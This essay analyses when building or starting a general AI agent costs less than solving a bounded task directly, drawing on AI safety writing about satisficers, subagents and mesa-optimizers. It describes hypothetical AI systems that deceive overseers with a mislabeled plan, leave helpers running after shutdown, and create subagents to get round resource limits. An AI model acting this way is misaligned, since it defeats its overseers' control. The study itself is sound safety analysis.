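# Cost comparison between building a general AI agent and solving a bounded task directly

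## The question and how to compare the costs

People who debate AI risk disagree about whether building a general AI agent is ever the cheapest way to do one limited job. Suppose someone asks a capable AI system for the best plan to reach a modest goal, such as a better delivery schedule for a small firm. The plan might be to create an autonomous agent and leave the work to it. Some writers on AI safety expect such plans to be common, even for small requests. Their critics reply that building such a broadly capable system is an expensive way to do a single task.

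Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made the argument in a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, *Tools want to become agents*. He imagined a "tool AI" that only works out plans and gives them to a person. The best plans efficiently use the resources this person controls, such as energy and money, and the AI is itself one of those resources, possibly the most powerful one. Armstrong concluded that for almost any goal, the best plan would be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The plan could also take a less obvious form, such as a complicated scheme that produces an agent as a side effect, or one that copies the system's software into an agent design.

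Some proposals for safe AI rely on keeping systems as tools or giving them only small jobs. If Armstrong is right, neither precaution is enough, because a person who follows the plan ends up with an autonomous system that nobody intended to make.

People who raise the cost objection can accept that an agent would do the job and that agents may be dangerous, but they deny that the best plan includes one. An economical plan has to count the compute, time and engineering effort that an agent takes, and a bounded task rarely justifies them. A reader commenting on Armstrong's post raised a different objection, that the instruction "do x and stop" would rule out helpers that carry on. The reply was that a system can suggest a plan containing an agent and then stop. The cost objection depends on the resources an agent requires, however the instruction is worded.

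Armstrong's side of the dispute also depends on a claim about relative cost, which can be false. His earlier post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), considers a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected result reaches a set level. The satisficer could pursue its goal by some direct strategy, or it could turn itself into a maximizer, which always picks the plan with the highest expected result, and let the maximizer work out the strategy. Armstrong wrote that if the strategy is complicated and the change is simple, the change is easier.

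### Tasks, agents and direct solutions

A bounded task has a definite end, and someone can deliver its result with limited resources in limited time. The engineer Eric Drexler defines an AI service in nearly the same words. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone's owner who wants the wake-up alarm half an hour later and all the other alarms off because tomorrow is a holiday. The task ends when the alarms are set that way.

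A direct solution is a program, model or procedure made for one kind of task, which does not choose its own goals or overall plan. Examples include a short script that shifts one alarm and disables the rest, and the route finder in Google Maps. People who think AI can stay a tool often cite the route finder. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes one of them, who says such software scores the possibilities and displays its conclusions but has no drive of its own.

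A general agent chooses its own steps toward a goal and can do so across many kinds of task, such as booking a flight and correcting a customer's invoice. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a language model, which can explain how to book a flight, from an agent, which visits the airline's website, fills in the forms and completes the purchase. To be general, an agent trained only on Delta's website must also work on Frontier's, and a truly general one must handle tasks unrelated to airlines.

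### Building, assembling and starting an agent

"Creating an agent" can mean very different amounts of work, and much of the dispute comes from people who have different amounts in mind.

*Building* an agent means training a new general model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million over twelve months. The final training runs of released models accounted for about 10% of the spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to things such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, so the cost of a final run alone badly understates the cost of building. According to estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive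 single runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports company spending of nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though no single model accounts for that sum.

*Assembling* an agent means adding tools and instructions to an existing model. In the design that Zhang and colleagues describe, a language model does the planning, and developers add a memory, a unit that calls outside software, and a unit that interprets web pages. The main expense is engineers' time, which ranges from an afternoon to several months.

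*Starting* an agent means running another copy of one that has already been built. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models each attempted 507 business tasks 20 times. Among the models with the best success rate for their price, a successful attempt cost between $0.13 and $0.48, including the cost of failed attempts. Both figures are more than ten orders of magnitude smaller than $5 billion.

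The cost objection is strongest against building an agent from scratch, since nobody trains a frontier model to move an alarm. But in Armstrong's thought experiment the capable system already exists, and the plan only requires turning it into an agent, which is assembling at most. Outside thought experiments, the finished agent increasingly exists too. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI companies try to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The developers pass their costs on to users in the price of each run.

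### The break-even rule

A small formula shows when an agent pays. Let G be the agent's fixed cost, meaning what someone must spend once before the first task, and let g be its run cost, the cost of each execution. Let D be the cost of making a direct solution for one kind of task, and d the run cost of that solution. There are K kinds of task, and each comes up n times. The agent then costs G + Kng in total, and the direct solutions cost KD + Knd. Rearranging the two totals gives the condition under which the agent is cheaper:

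G < K × [D − n(g − d)]

The bracketed term is the agent's advantage on one kind of task. Using the agent saves D, the cost of making a direct solution, but adds g − d on every repetition, since an agent that reasons through each case usually costs more to run than a script.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the agent costs $1,000,000 to build and $2 per run, while a direct solution costs $5,000 to build and $0.02 per run.

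| Repetitions of each kind (n) | Agent's advantage per kind | Agent pays from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,998 | 201 kinds of task |
| 100 | $4,802 | 209 kinds |
| 1,000 | $3,020 | 332 kinds |
| 2,000 | $1,040 | 962 kinds |
| 10,000 | −$14,800 | never |

Each new kind of task the agent handles avoids a $5,000 development job, but the direct solution becomes the better choice when each task is repeated often enough. At 10,000 repetitions, the agent costs more than the direct solution on each kind of task, so adding more kinds increases the loss.

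For a single request, K and n are both 1, so building the agent is cheaper only if its fixed cost, G, is below $4,998. At $1,000,000, G is about 200 times that limit, which is the cost objection to building an agent for one request. If the agent already exists, G is zero, and using it is cheaper for any task that comes up no more than about 2,525 times ($5,000 divided by $1.98). The cost objection therefore doesn't apply to using an existing agent for such a task, unless a direct solution also exists. In that case D is zero as well, and the script or the route finder is cheaper from the first run.

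García-Carrasco and colleagues also divide development cost by the saving per run, and they measured break-even points of 31 to 50 executions for three everyday tasks. These are far below 2,525, so only the direction in which the invented figures move is meaningful.

In real workloads, some kinds of task come up daily and others once a year, whereas the formula treats them as equally frequent. A firm can write scripts for the frequent jobs and leave the rare ones to an agent, in which case only the rare ones help to repay G. A general design also doesn't always produce a general agent. Zhang and colleagues distinguish agents that cope with unfamiliar tasks from frameworks that do well on each new kind of task only after training on data for it. That training adds a cost for each kind, which must be subtracted from the bracket in the formula. At $1,000 per kind, the threshold for 100 repetitions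 rises from 209 kinds to 264.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of the agent's $2 run followed that trend for a year and nothing else changed, the limit for an existing agent would rise from 2,525 repetitions to about 37,000. But D would probably fall too, because AI models now write much of the software that serves as a direct solution. If D also fell 13-fold, the limit would be only about 2,900, so cheaper AI does not necessarily make the agent the cheaper option.

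### When attempts fail

The comparison so far has assumed that every run succeeds. The usual correction, given in *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), is to divide the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average, so an agent that costs $2 per run and succeeds half the time costs an average of $4 per success. If the agent never succeeds, the cost is infinite. The same calculation works for a human expert, whose success rate is near one and whose cost is their pay for the time the problem takes.

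The correction can reverse a ranking of models by price. Erol and colleagues estimated the expected cost of solving a problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students, with a human expert always available as the alternative. The expected cost was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small, cheap model, and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model whose tokens cost more. *Efficient Agents* (2025) applies the same measure to agents instead of single answers.

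In the break-even rule, cost per success replaces g and d. If the invented agent succeeds half the time and the direct solution always does, the threshold at 100 repetitions rises only from 209 kinds of task to 218, but the limit for an existing agent drops by half, to about 1,256 repetitions. Reliability therefore matters much more when deciding whether to keep using an agent for a frequent task than when deciding whether to pay a large fixed cost for many rare ones.

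All this holds only if someone notices the failures and can try again. An average success rate can also mislead. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Finishing every task takes an average of 5.6 attempts per task, not the two implied by the 50% average success rate, because most of the attempts go to the hard half. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) treats the general case, assuming a perfect check on every answer. If every problem has the same success rate, the share still unsolved after k attempts shrinks exponentially. With enough very hard problems in the mix, it shrinks only as a power of k, and the last few successes become very expensive.

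Some users cannot accept retries. A company that lets an agent change customer records, for example, wants it to be right every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* therefore also divides each model's total bill by the number of tasks the model completed in all 20 attempts. GPT-5.6-sol, which has the lowest cost per success, ranks third on this measure, while GPT-6 Astra rises from eighth to second.

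### What the money figures leave out

Delay is the easiest missing factor to add to the comparison. *SkillJuror* (2026) reports minutes per success, which is the total time spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeeded. Cost per success is calculated the same way. The work behind fixed costs also takes time. A model that takes months to train can't be used to set an alarm for tomorrow, however much it would save later.

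Checking is often the larger cost. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that comparing several answers and taking the most common one costs almost nothing, whereas using a separate model to judge them can add significantly to the cost. Human checking costs more. If someone paid $40 an hour spends three minutes checking each of the hypothetical agent's attempts, each attempt costs $4 instead of $2. At a 50% success rate, this lowers the limit for an existing agent from 1,256 repetitions to about 626. A script also needs checking, but its owner can do most of it once, before the script runs.

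In principle, the cost of a run should include the expected damage from the agent. Unlike a wrong answer on a screen, which can be fixed by trying again, a wrong payment or a deleted file may be impossible to undo. If one run in 10,000 does $50,000 of damage, that adds an average of $5 to the cost of each run, more than the $2 the agent costs to operate. In practice, nobody has good estimates of how likely or how large the damage is for a system that chooses its own steps. One reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* described the case that worries AI safety researchers, a resource-gathering "minion" that carries on unsupervised after its maker has what it needed. Armstrong's tool AI looks for the plan that makes the best use of its controller's resources, and it counts damage to anyone else only if the controller thought to include it.

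## Ten paperclips: would an AI with a limited goal build an agent to reach it?

The break-even rule assumes that a person pays the costs and chooses the cheaper option. In Armstrong's thought experiments, an AI system makes the choice, and its goal may give no weight to those costs. The usual test case is a system with a deliberately trivial goal, making about ten paperclips. Skeptics see no danger in such a system. *Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a powerful AI that has a paperclip factory and the goal of building exactly one paperclip. In this view, the AI would have no reason to subjugate humanity even if it could. Armstrong sees a danger because building a stronger agent might be the easiest way to finish even a small job.

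### From satisficer to maximizer

The satisficer in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* measures how good an outcome is (its utility) by the number of paperclips, and it aims for an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it stops. A maximizer with the same utility would keep turning material into paperclips. One that valued only the first ten would keep recounting them, because each recount would make it slightly more certain that there were ten. The satisficer does neither, so it looks like a safe design.

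Armstrong then compares a world that contains a maximizer of some utility U with a world that contains an otherwise equal satisficer. If E stands for the expected value, the claim is:

E(U, given a maximizer of U) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer of U)

The maximizer always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes chooses one with lower expected utility. Armstrong therefore argued that, except in worlds where other agents punish maximizers, a satisficer does at least as well by rewriting itself as a maximizer that carries out its strategy, S, as by carrying out S directly. He also assumed that S is complicated and rewriting is simple, which makes rewriting the easier route. He thought this assumption would hold for a system that can already improve itself. He concluded that people should expect satisficers to be as dangerous as maximizers unless programmers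 find a way to ban every variant of this rewriting.

The inequality shows that a maximizer would produce more, but a satisficer has no use for more than its target, so the inequality alone doesn't show that a satisficer would become a maximizer. A reader asked why a satisficer that already expected to reach its target would change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not. That answer applies only to satisficers that are falling short. A system with a wire-bending machine and a meter of wire can already make ten paperclips, so it has no reason to build an agent.

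Armstrong's satisficer is indifferent among all plans that reach its level, so it has no reason to build an agent but also no reason not to. When a reader asked how it would choose between 20 certain paperclips and a 90% chance of an astronomical number, Armstrong answered that both were good enough and that the system would need some sort of tie-breaker. Another reader pointed out that a satisficer searches until it finds an acceptable action, so its choice depends on the order in which the actions come up. The effort a plan takes affects the choice only through this search. If the search begins with short, simple plans, "bend the wire" will almost certainly come up before "rewrite myself".

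The premise about cost is also weak because rewriting doesn't remove the work of S, which the new maximizer still has to do. The indirect route saves effort overall only if the maximizer is so much more efficient than the satisficer that it makes up for the effort of rewriting. Making ten paperclips takes so little work that there is almost none to save, while curing a disease might leave a lot to save. For small jobs, the indirect route looks easier only if the satisficer counts its effort before the change and ignores the effort that comes after.

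Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same premise in *Can we just make it lazy?*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They ask the reader to picture a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hand over all the work. They expect that an AI that merely did the job and stopped would find it "just as easy" to build such a mind once it was smart enough. But greater intelligence would make the job easier as well as making an agent easier to build. Their argument is more persuasive for tasks that remain hard for the lazy system even when it could easily build a better worker.

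### The game show

A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which the satisficer does have to change. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down.

Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, since they meet her target. Her expected result before the toss is then ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expected result to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That is enough to meet her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

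Armstrong liked the example and added it to his post. Other readers were less sure what it proved. Sally's difficulty is that she can't rely on her later self to refuse the first prize. A satisficer that chose a complete strategy in advance and kept to it would avoid this difficulty without needing to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this as further support, because such a satisficer would already be behaving like a maximizer. But it would behave that way only when nothing less would reach the target. One reader noted that it could still apply its old tie-breaking rule if several strategies were adequate.

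In the example, Sally loses no paperclips by turning herself into a maximizer. As a maximizer she reaches exactly 9, so any loss would leave her short of her target. If the rewriting used up a tenth of a paperclip, she would expect 8.9 and miss her target whether or not she made the change. She could also reach the same 9 with a much smaller change, by adopting the single rule "refuse the first prize". The example establishes that a satisficer may need to alter its future behavior, but not that it needs a general maximizer to do so.

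### Helpers, and the AI as a resource

A satisficer could also leave itself unchanged and build another agent. Tim Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence* (2009) describes a machine that obeys an order to switch itself off but leaves behind "an army of its minions and hired help" that continue its work. Tyler was also the reader of Armstrong's post who warned of the unsupervised "minion". He thought building such a resource-gathering maximizer was often a simple and effective way to satisfice.

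According to Tyler, a machine might want helpers because they multiply its power, and because spreading out its sensors and tools keeps an attack on its center from stopping it. Setting an end date doesn't solve the problem, because a machine that cares about the world after that date has a motive to leave helpers behind to manage it, and one that doesn't care has no motive to clean up. Tyler still thought the problem "reasonably tractable". He proposed that the machine count its helpers as parts of itself, keep track of its subcontractors, and spend some time inactive before anyone switches it off, so that it has a reason to tell them all to stop.

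A resource-gathering helper is worth building when its maker lacks resources. The shortage would have to be severe to justify building one for ten paperclips. The helper also wouldn't need to be a general agent. Another commenter suggested a self-copying paperclip machine, which would be far from a maximizer but still extremely dangerous.

In *Tools want to become agents*, the tool AI is already one of its controller's resources, so the objection that building an agent takes more resources than doing the task directly is weaker there. A skeptical reader still asked why anyone would need agency to solve problems that don't require it. Armstrong replied that, given a superintelligent AI, agency may be the most efficient way to solve problems, and may be the only way to solve some difficult ones.

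His position depends on how the tool ranks its plans, which the post and the comments describe differently. In the post, the best plans use the controller's resources in "the most effective and economic way". In the comments, Armstrong considers a tool that looks for the plan with the highest chance of success. Its two leading plans would both make it an agent with plenty of resources. One is labeled honestly, so somebody would object and stop it. The other is labeled "How to give everyone a hug and a pony", and nobody would object until too late. The tool recommends the mislabeled plan, and so deceives people without intending to.

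That ranking ignores cost. If the tool also had to economize, it would probably rank a page of instructions for bending wire above "turn me into an agent" when the goal is only ten paperclips. But an instruction to economize covers only the costs somebody has listed. One commenter imagined a machine with two modules, each useful for one type of problem. Asked to solve a problem of one type as cheaply as possible, the machine sells the other module on eBay, because it doesn't account for its owner needing that module tomorrow.

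### How the definition changes the answer

Much of the discussion under the 2011 post concerned what a satisficer is. Armstrong's version is satisfied once the expected number of paperclips reaches 9. One reader noticed that it would accept a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of yielding 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10. A system that gave no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth, and maximized expected credit, would value the same gamble at practically nothing. It would choose nine certain paperclips instead, and an ordinary paperclip maximizer would be a poor replacement for it.

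Another reader proposed an agent whose utility is 1 if the expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. That agent would strictly prefer to stay as it is, because a paperclip maximizer would make too many. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility, and that their disagreement was now about words. The reader largely agreed.

The wording does affect behavior, though. If the utility rewards exactly nine paperclips and penalizes any excess, the agent has no reason to make more, but it still has a reason to check the count. Armstrong suggested that such an agent might take over the universe to build ever better ways of verifying the count. A commenter replied that designers would normally limit its time and resources.

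Armstrong returned to the problem in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), with a design he called a doubly bounded satisficer. It acts to keep the expected value of its utility function U between a lower bound q and an upper bound r. In general it won't turn itself into a maximizer of U, since that could take the expected value above r.

He tested the design on a simple choice. The agent will see two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, and will receive the one it picks. If its band is narrow and lies around ½, picking at random is good enough, because a random pick averages ½. If the band lies around ⅔, the agent has to take the larger number nearly every time, because the larger of two such numbers averages ⅔. It then behaves almost exactly like a maximizer. The upper bound restrains the agent only when the band lies well below the best achievable result.

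Armstrong described the design as not directly useful, and said only that it doesn't turn into a maximizer, "at least not directly". When there is no uncertainty, it may still turn itself into a maximizer of a different quantity, which equals 1 when U is inside the band and 0 otherwise. The two bounds don't penalize effort or spending, so building a helper that aims for the middle of the band is as acceptable as doing the work directly.

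### When cost enters the decision

Some readers wanted to build cost into the definition. One suggested that a maximizer's utility is p, the number of paperclips, whereas a satisficer's is p − c, where c is the cost of the optimization. The p − c agent stops when more effort would add more to c than to p. A commenter on Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) similarly described a satisficer as an agent whose utility includes a negative term for disruption and effort. Under these definitions, an agent doesn't become a maximizer of paperclips alone, because that maximizer would ignore costs the agent cares about.

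Without such a term, an agent can keep working without limit on even a small goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes his example of an agent that wants only ten paperclips but still finds further effort worthwhile when the job looks finished. The economist Joshua Gans (2017) explains why in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, using Bostrom's example of a million paperclips. An agent that reasons by probability can't be completely certain that it has met its goal, so it makes more paperclips or builds more computing power to check.

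A system that maximizes only its chance of success will build an agent if doing so raises that chance even slightly. The money and time this takes will deter it only if spending them makes success less likely, for instance by leaving too little money for wire or too little time before a deadline. They won't deter a system with abundant resources.

A system that pays for what it uses follows a different rule. It adds an agent only if

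value of success × gain in probability > added cost

Suppose the direct plan works with probability 0.99, and an agent costing $10,000 would raise that to 0.999. The agent is worth building only if success is worth more than $10,000 ÷ 0.009, or about $1.1 million. For a box of paperclips worth a dollar, the system should spend less than one cent on the improvement. The threshold can be much lower when the direct plan is unreliable or the agent is cheap.

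| Success rate of the direct plan | Success rate with an agent | Value needed if the agent costs $10,000 | Value needed if it costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.999 | $20,040 | $2.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | $101,010 | $10.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | $1,111,111 | $111.11 |
| 0.998 | 0.999 | $10,000,000 | $1,000 |

If an agent cost $1, the expense would be justified for many ordinary jobs where the direct plan often fails, but not for making ten paperclips with a working machine. That price is closer to the cost of starting an existing agent than of building one.

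An AI system's design determines whether it will build an agent only when doing so takes fewer resources than solving the task directly. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) builds on Herbert Simon's concept of bounded rationality, the idea that decision-makers look for an adequate course of action because they can't compute the best one. The paper describes an agent as continually deciding how much computation, money and human attention to use and how much risk to take, including when making the decision itself. On this account, budgets and stopping rules are part of what an agent does. This is a proposal for how to think about such systems, and it doesn't guarantee that every developer will set the budgets well.

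*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to the common argument that AI systems will seek power because power would help with almost any goal. The fact that a resource would make a goal easier to reach doesn't show that an agent will pursue the resource, since agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest for one. Likewise, a system won't necessarily build an agent just because doing so would raise the chance of getting ten paperclips. A cost term is one way to make the system's other goals count. A system with a single goal and no cost term has nothing to weigh against building the agent.

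### The builder's own control problem

A new agent can also prevent its maker from reaching the goal, because it may pursue something else. An AI that builds an agent has to guard against this, as a human does. One reader of the 2014 post thought that an AI would therefore prefer to create more tools rather than agents, since agents are harder to predict, even for other AIs.

The law professor Peter Salib develops this idea at length in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He imagines a paperclip-making system, AI1, that could build a more capable AI2. If AI1 copies its goal into AI2, and that goal credits each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, AI1 has created a stronger competitor for the same metal. Even if the two systems shared a single objective, they might learn to value different things from it. Suppose training rewarded AI1 for bending metal into paperclip shapes,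 and it came to value the bending itself. AI2 might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. AI2 would then make more paperclips, but by AI1's values it would be wasting metal.

Researchers have observed this kind of mislearned goal on a small scale. In an experiment that Salib describes, they trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment where chests always outnumbered keys. They then moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It collected every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

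Copying would avoid new training. Salib objects that a goal such as "maximize the metal that AI1 bends" refers to one particular system, so even exact copies would be rivals. He considers faster hardware a relatively safe improvement, but it might require the AI to build a semiconductor factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing. He predicts that AI systems at roughly human level would prefer to wait, because he expects abilities to appear in order of difficulty. Recognizing the danger of a misaligned successor should be easiest, improving oneself harder, and aligning the improved version hardest.

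Critics of this argument have pointed to forms of control that take fewer resources. An AI could delete each copy as soon as it finished its task, and forbid copies from copying themselves. An AI that expected people to shut it down might also accept an imperfect successor, because the alternative would be worse for its goal. Human developers can also keep improving AI systems, whatever those systems would prefer.

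A satisficer that needs only ten paperclips also has an easier alignment problem than a maximizer. Salib's AI1's goal is as much bent metal as possible, so it could lose an enormous amount if its successor were disloyal. The satisficer needs its helper to behave only until the ten paperclips exist and are secure. It loses nothing from what the helper does to the rest of the world afterwards, but the danger to everyone else is just as great as with a maximizer.

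Some risk remains that the helper will have another goal and ruin the job, and this can deter even a system that ignores money. In the earlier example, the direct plan works with probability 0.99 and the helper would raise this to 0.999. If the probability that the helper ruins the job in this way is m, the system succeeds with probability 0.999 × (1 − m), which is better than 0.99 only if m is below about 0.9%. A 1% risk is therefore enough to make the helper a bad choice, even if it costs nothing. The risk is a weaker deterrent when the direct plan is less reliable. If that plan works only half the time, the system gains from using the helper at any risk up to almost 50%.

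Gans used an economic model to reach a stronger conclusion about the kind of helper Tyler had in mind. In the model, a more powerful agent can take everything that a weaker one owns. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power at the fastest rate requires an AI specialized in gaining power. A paperclip AI could switch on such a specialist, but it knows that the specialist would use every resource to gain more power and return none for paperclips. Gans therefore concludes that the paperclip AI will leave the specialist off. Tyler's satisficer, by contrast, builds its resource gatherer because it expects to benefit from the resources.

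According to Salib, Gans's model assumes that an AI can improve only through narrower specialists and that it can't solve the alignment problem. He calls both assumptions strong. If the paperclip AI could build a gatherer that reliably handed over the metal, Gans's result would not follow.

Errors may also accumulate over a series of successors. Earlier theoretical work found that a perfect maximizer preserves its goal when it modifies itself, provided that it judges the consequences by its current goal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) considers imperfect agents. In its formal model, an agent that sometimes makes suboptimal decisions can lose alignment exponentially through repeated self-modification, whereas an agent whose only flaw is inaccurate knowledge does not. A system that plans to improve itself many times therefore has much more reason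 to hesitate than one that needs a single helper for one job and takes this risk only once.

### Whether a limit on resources is enough

If the resources needed to build an agent deter an AI from building one, designers might penalize the AI for using resources. A commenter on Armstrong's *Unoptimised vs anti-optimised* (2015) proposed an AI that minimizes its use of processor cycles and is therefore lazy. The reply was that a few cycles are enough to create a subagent without the restriction.

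In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong describes a loophole in limits on an AI's resources. If a programmer tells an AI to achieve X using only a certain number of computer cycles, the AI can comply by creating a subagent that pursues X without that limit. Limits on energy have the same loophole. Armstrong adds that the AI must be able to create the subagent within its own limit. This condition matters a great deal for the cost objection, because a tight limit would stop an AI from training a new general model but might not stop it from starting a copy of a finished one, or from writing a short program that does so.

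Suppose the direct plan takes 1,000 units of computing, while writing a helper agent takes 50 and the helper then uses 100,000. An AI penalized only for its own computing compares 50 with 1,000 and builds the helper. If the penalty also covered the helper's computing, the AI would compare 100,050 with 1,000 and do the job itself. A penalty on resource use can therefore encourage an AI to build agents when it doesn't count the resources those agents use.

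The obvious fix is to count whatever an AI's helpers use toward the AI's own total, much as Tyler wanted the machine to count its helpers as parts of itself. This requires defining a helper, or subagent, which Armstrong thought was almost impossible. He asked whether a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate would count as a subagent. Any definition gives the AI a reason to create something that falls just outside it.

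*Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) tries to grade helpers by how much information they process. An AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals all the others. Clippy will soon be asleep, but it can program a simple robot to go in its place. A few seconds after Clippy falls asleep, someone will announce the right door. A robot that walks to a random door succeeds 1% of the time, and one that listens to the announcement succeeds every time.

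The listening robot is well worth building, and it is hardly an agent. It needs only one instruction, to go to the door named in the announcement. Armstrong then adds a human guard. A robot with a powerful enough weapon could remove the guard with little thought, but an unarmed one would have to bargain, charm or trick its way past. As the obstacles become less predictable, the robot needs more general abilities, so a more capable helper starts to be worth building. Armstrong hoped to turn such differences into a definition, but expected this to fail without some further idea.

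Armstrong had more hope for methods that limit an AI's total influence on the world. They count a subagent's effects along with the AI's own, so a powerful subagent would break the limit, even though they don't forbid subagents or require the AI to shut them down. The protection depends on how influence is defined, and he warned that the definition might have loopholes.

Developers could also try to train the laziness in. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a large international project that penalizes an AI for doing too much or persisting too long on practice problems. They predict that this would be a superficial fix that failed as the AI became more capable and began to modify itself. Their reason is what they see as a recurring lesson of alignment research, that "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler and more stable plan than "push a little, and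 build nothing that pushes harder". They report no experiment comparing the two. They also doubt that any company would pay for such training, since customers want agents that persist.

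## Mazes and board games: when training favors a general search procedure

In the paperclip cases, an AI system decides whether to build an agent. Training can produce something similar without anyone deciding to build it. A training process adjusts a network's internal numbers until the network scores well on its task. The resulting network may have a fixed response for each situation it is likely to face, or it may search for good actions itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines which conditions favor search.

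Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". A mesa-optimizer differs from the subagents that worried Armstrong because the network runs a search to solve the task and hasn't created a second agent.

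### Tuned habits and built-in search

A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network gains nothing from learning to search. Go and chess have far too many positions for learned habits to cover them all. In 2019 the best programs for these games combined learned habits with a hand-written tree search, which tries out moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network trained to play chess well without this search would plausibly have to learn something like it.

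Their reason is that a search during play only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to find habits that work in every position the network might encounter. They compare this with evolution. Plants follow fairly simple fixed policies because evolution had to tune them for a wide range of conditions, while animals with nervous systems can work out a response to the conditions they face.

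To compare the effort of training with that of the network's own search, Hubinger and colleagues measure both in bits. A process supplies one bit each time it halves the set of candidate policies, so narrowing 1,024 candidates to one takes 10 bits. They hypothesize that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, which can come from either process.

### A toy model of the choice

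The model has four quantities. P is the total optimization effort of the training process, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. N is the number of distinct situations, each of which needs its own policy. The search power built into the network is x, and f(x) is the training effort needed to produce that much search power.

After paying for the search, training has P − f(x) left for tuning habits and must divide it among N situations. The search doesn't have to be divided, because the network applies all of it to whichever situation comes up. The total effort that benefits each situation is therefore

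(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training ends at the x that makes this total largest. One more unit of search adds 1 to the total. It also takes f′(x) bits away from tuning, which lowers the total by f′(x)/N. The two effects balance when

f′(x) = N

With more situations, the last unit of search is worth adding even if it takes more resources. The condition gives the best amount of search for a network that does some, but a network with no search may still do better, so one has to compare the two networks' totals.

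Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = 30 + x² for any x above zero. The 30 is the effort needed before any search works. A network without search needs no such effort, so f(0) = 0. Since f′(x) = 2x, the best search power is N/2, as long as there is enough training effort to reach it.

| Situations (N) | Total with habits only | Best search power (x) | Total with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 0.50 | 70.25 |
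| 10 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 9.50 |
| 11 | 9.09 | 5.50 | 9.11 |
| 12 | 8.33 | 6.00 | 8.83 |
| 16 | 6.25 | 8.00 | 8.38 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 8.37 | 8.37 |

Search is worthwhile only with eleven or more situations. With 17 or more, satisfying the condition would take more search than 100 bits allow, so all the effort goes into search and x stays at √70, or about 8.37.

Training favors search when N, the number of situations, is larger than f(x)/x, the average training effort per unit of search. That average is lowest at x = √30, where it is about 10.95, so the threshold is 11 situations. Raising P above 60, the effort needed for that much search, doesn't change the threshold. With P = 40 the threshold rises to 13 situations, and with P at 30 or less training can't produce any search. Without the start-up effort, a little search would be worthwhile even for a single situation. The start-up effort plays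 the same part here as the agent's fixed cost, G, in the break-even rule.

### Which assumptions are doubtful

Hubinger and colleagues describe their model as a toy with many questionable simplifications. One is the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. Chess positions vary widely, but "protect the king" is good advice in most of them. If 1,000 situations fall into eight groups and one habit serves each group, the effective N is eight, which is too small to favor search in the example. They concede that N is somewhat vague because one can divide an environment into situations at several levels of detail.

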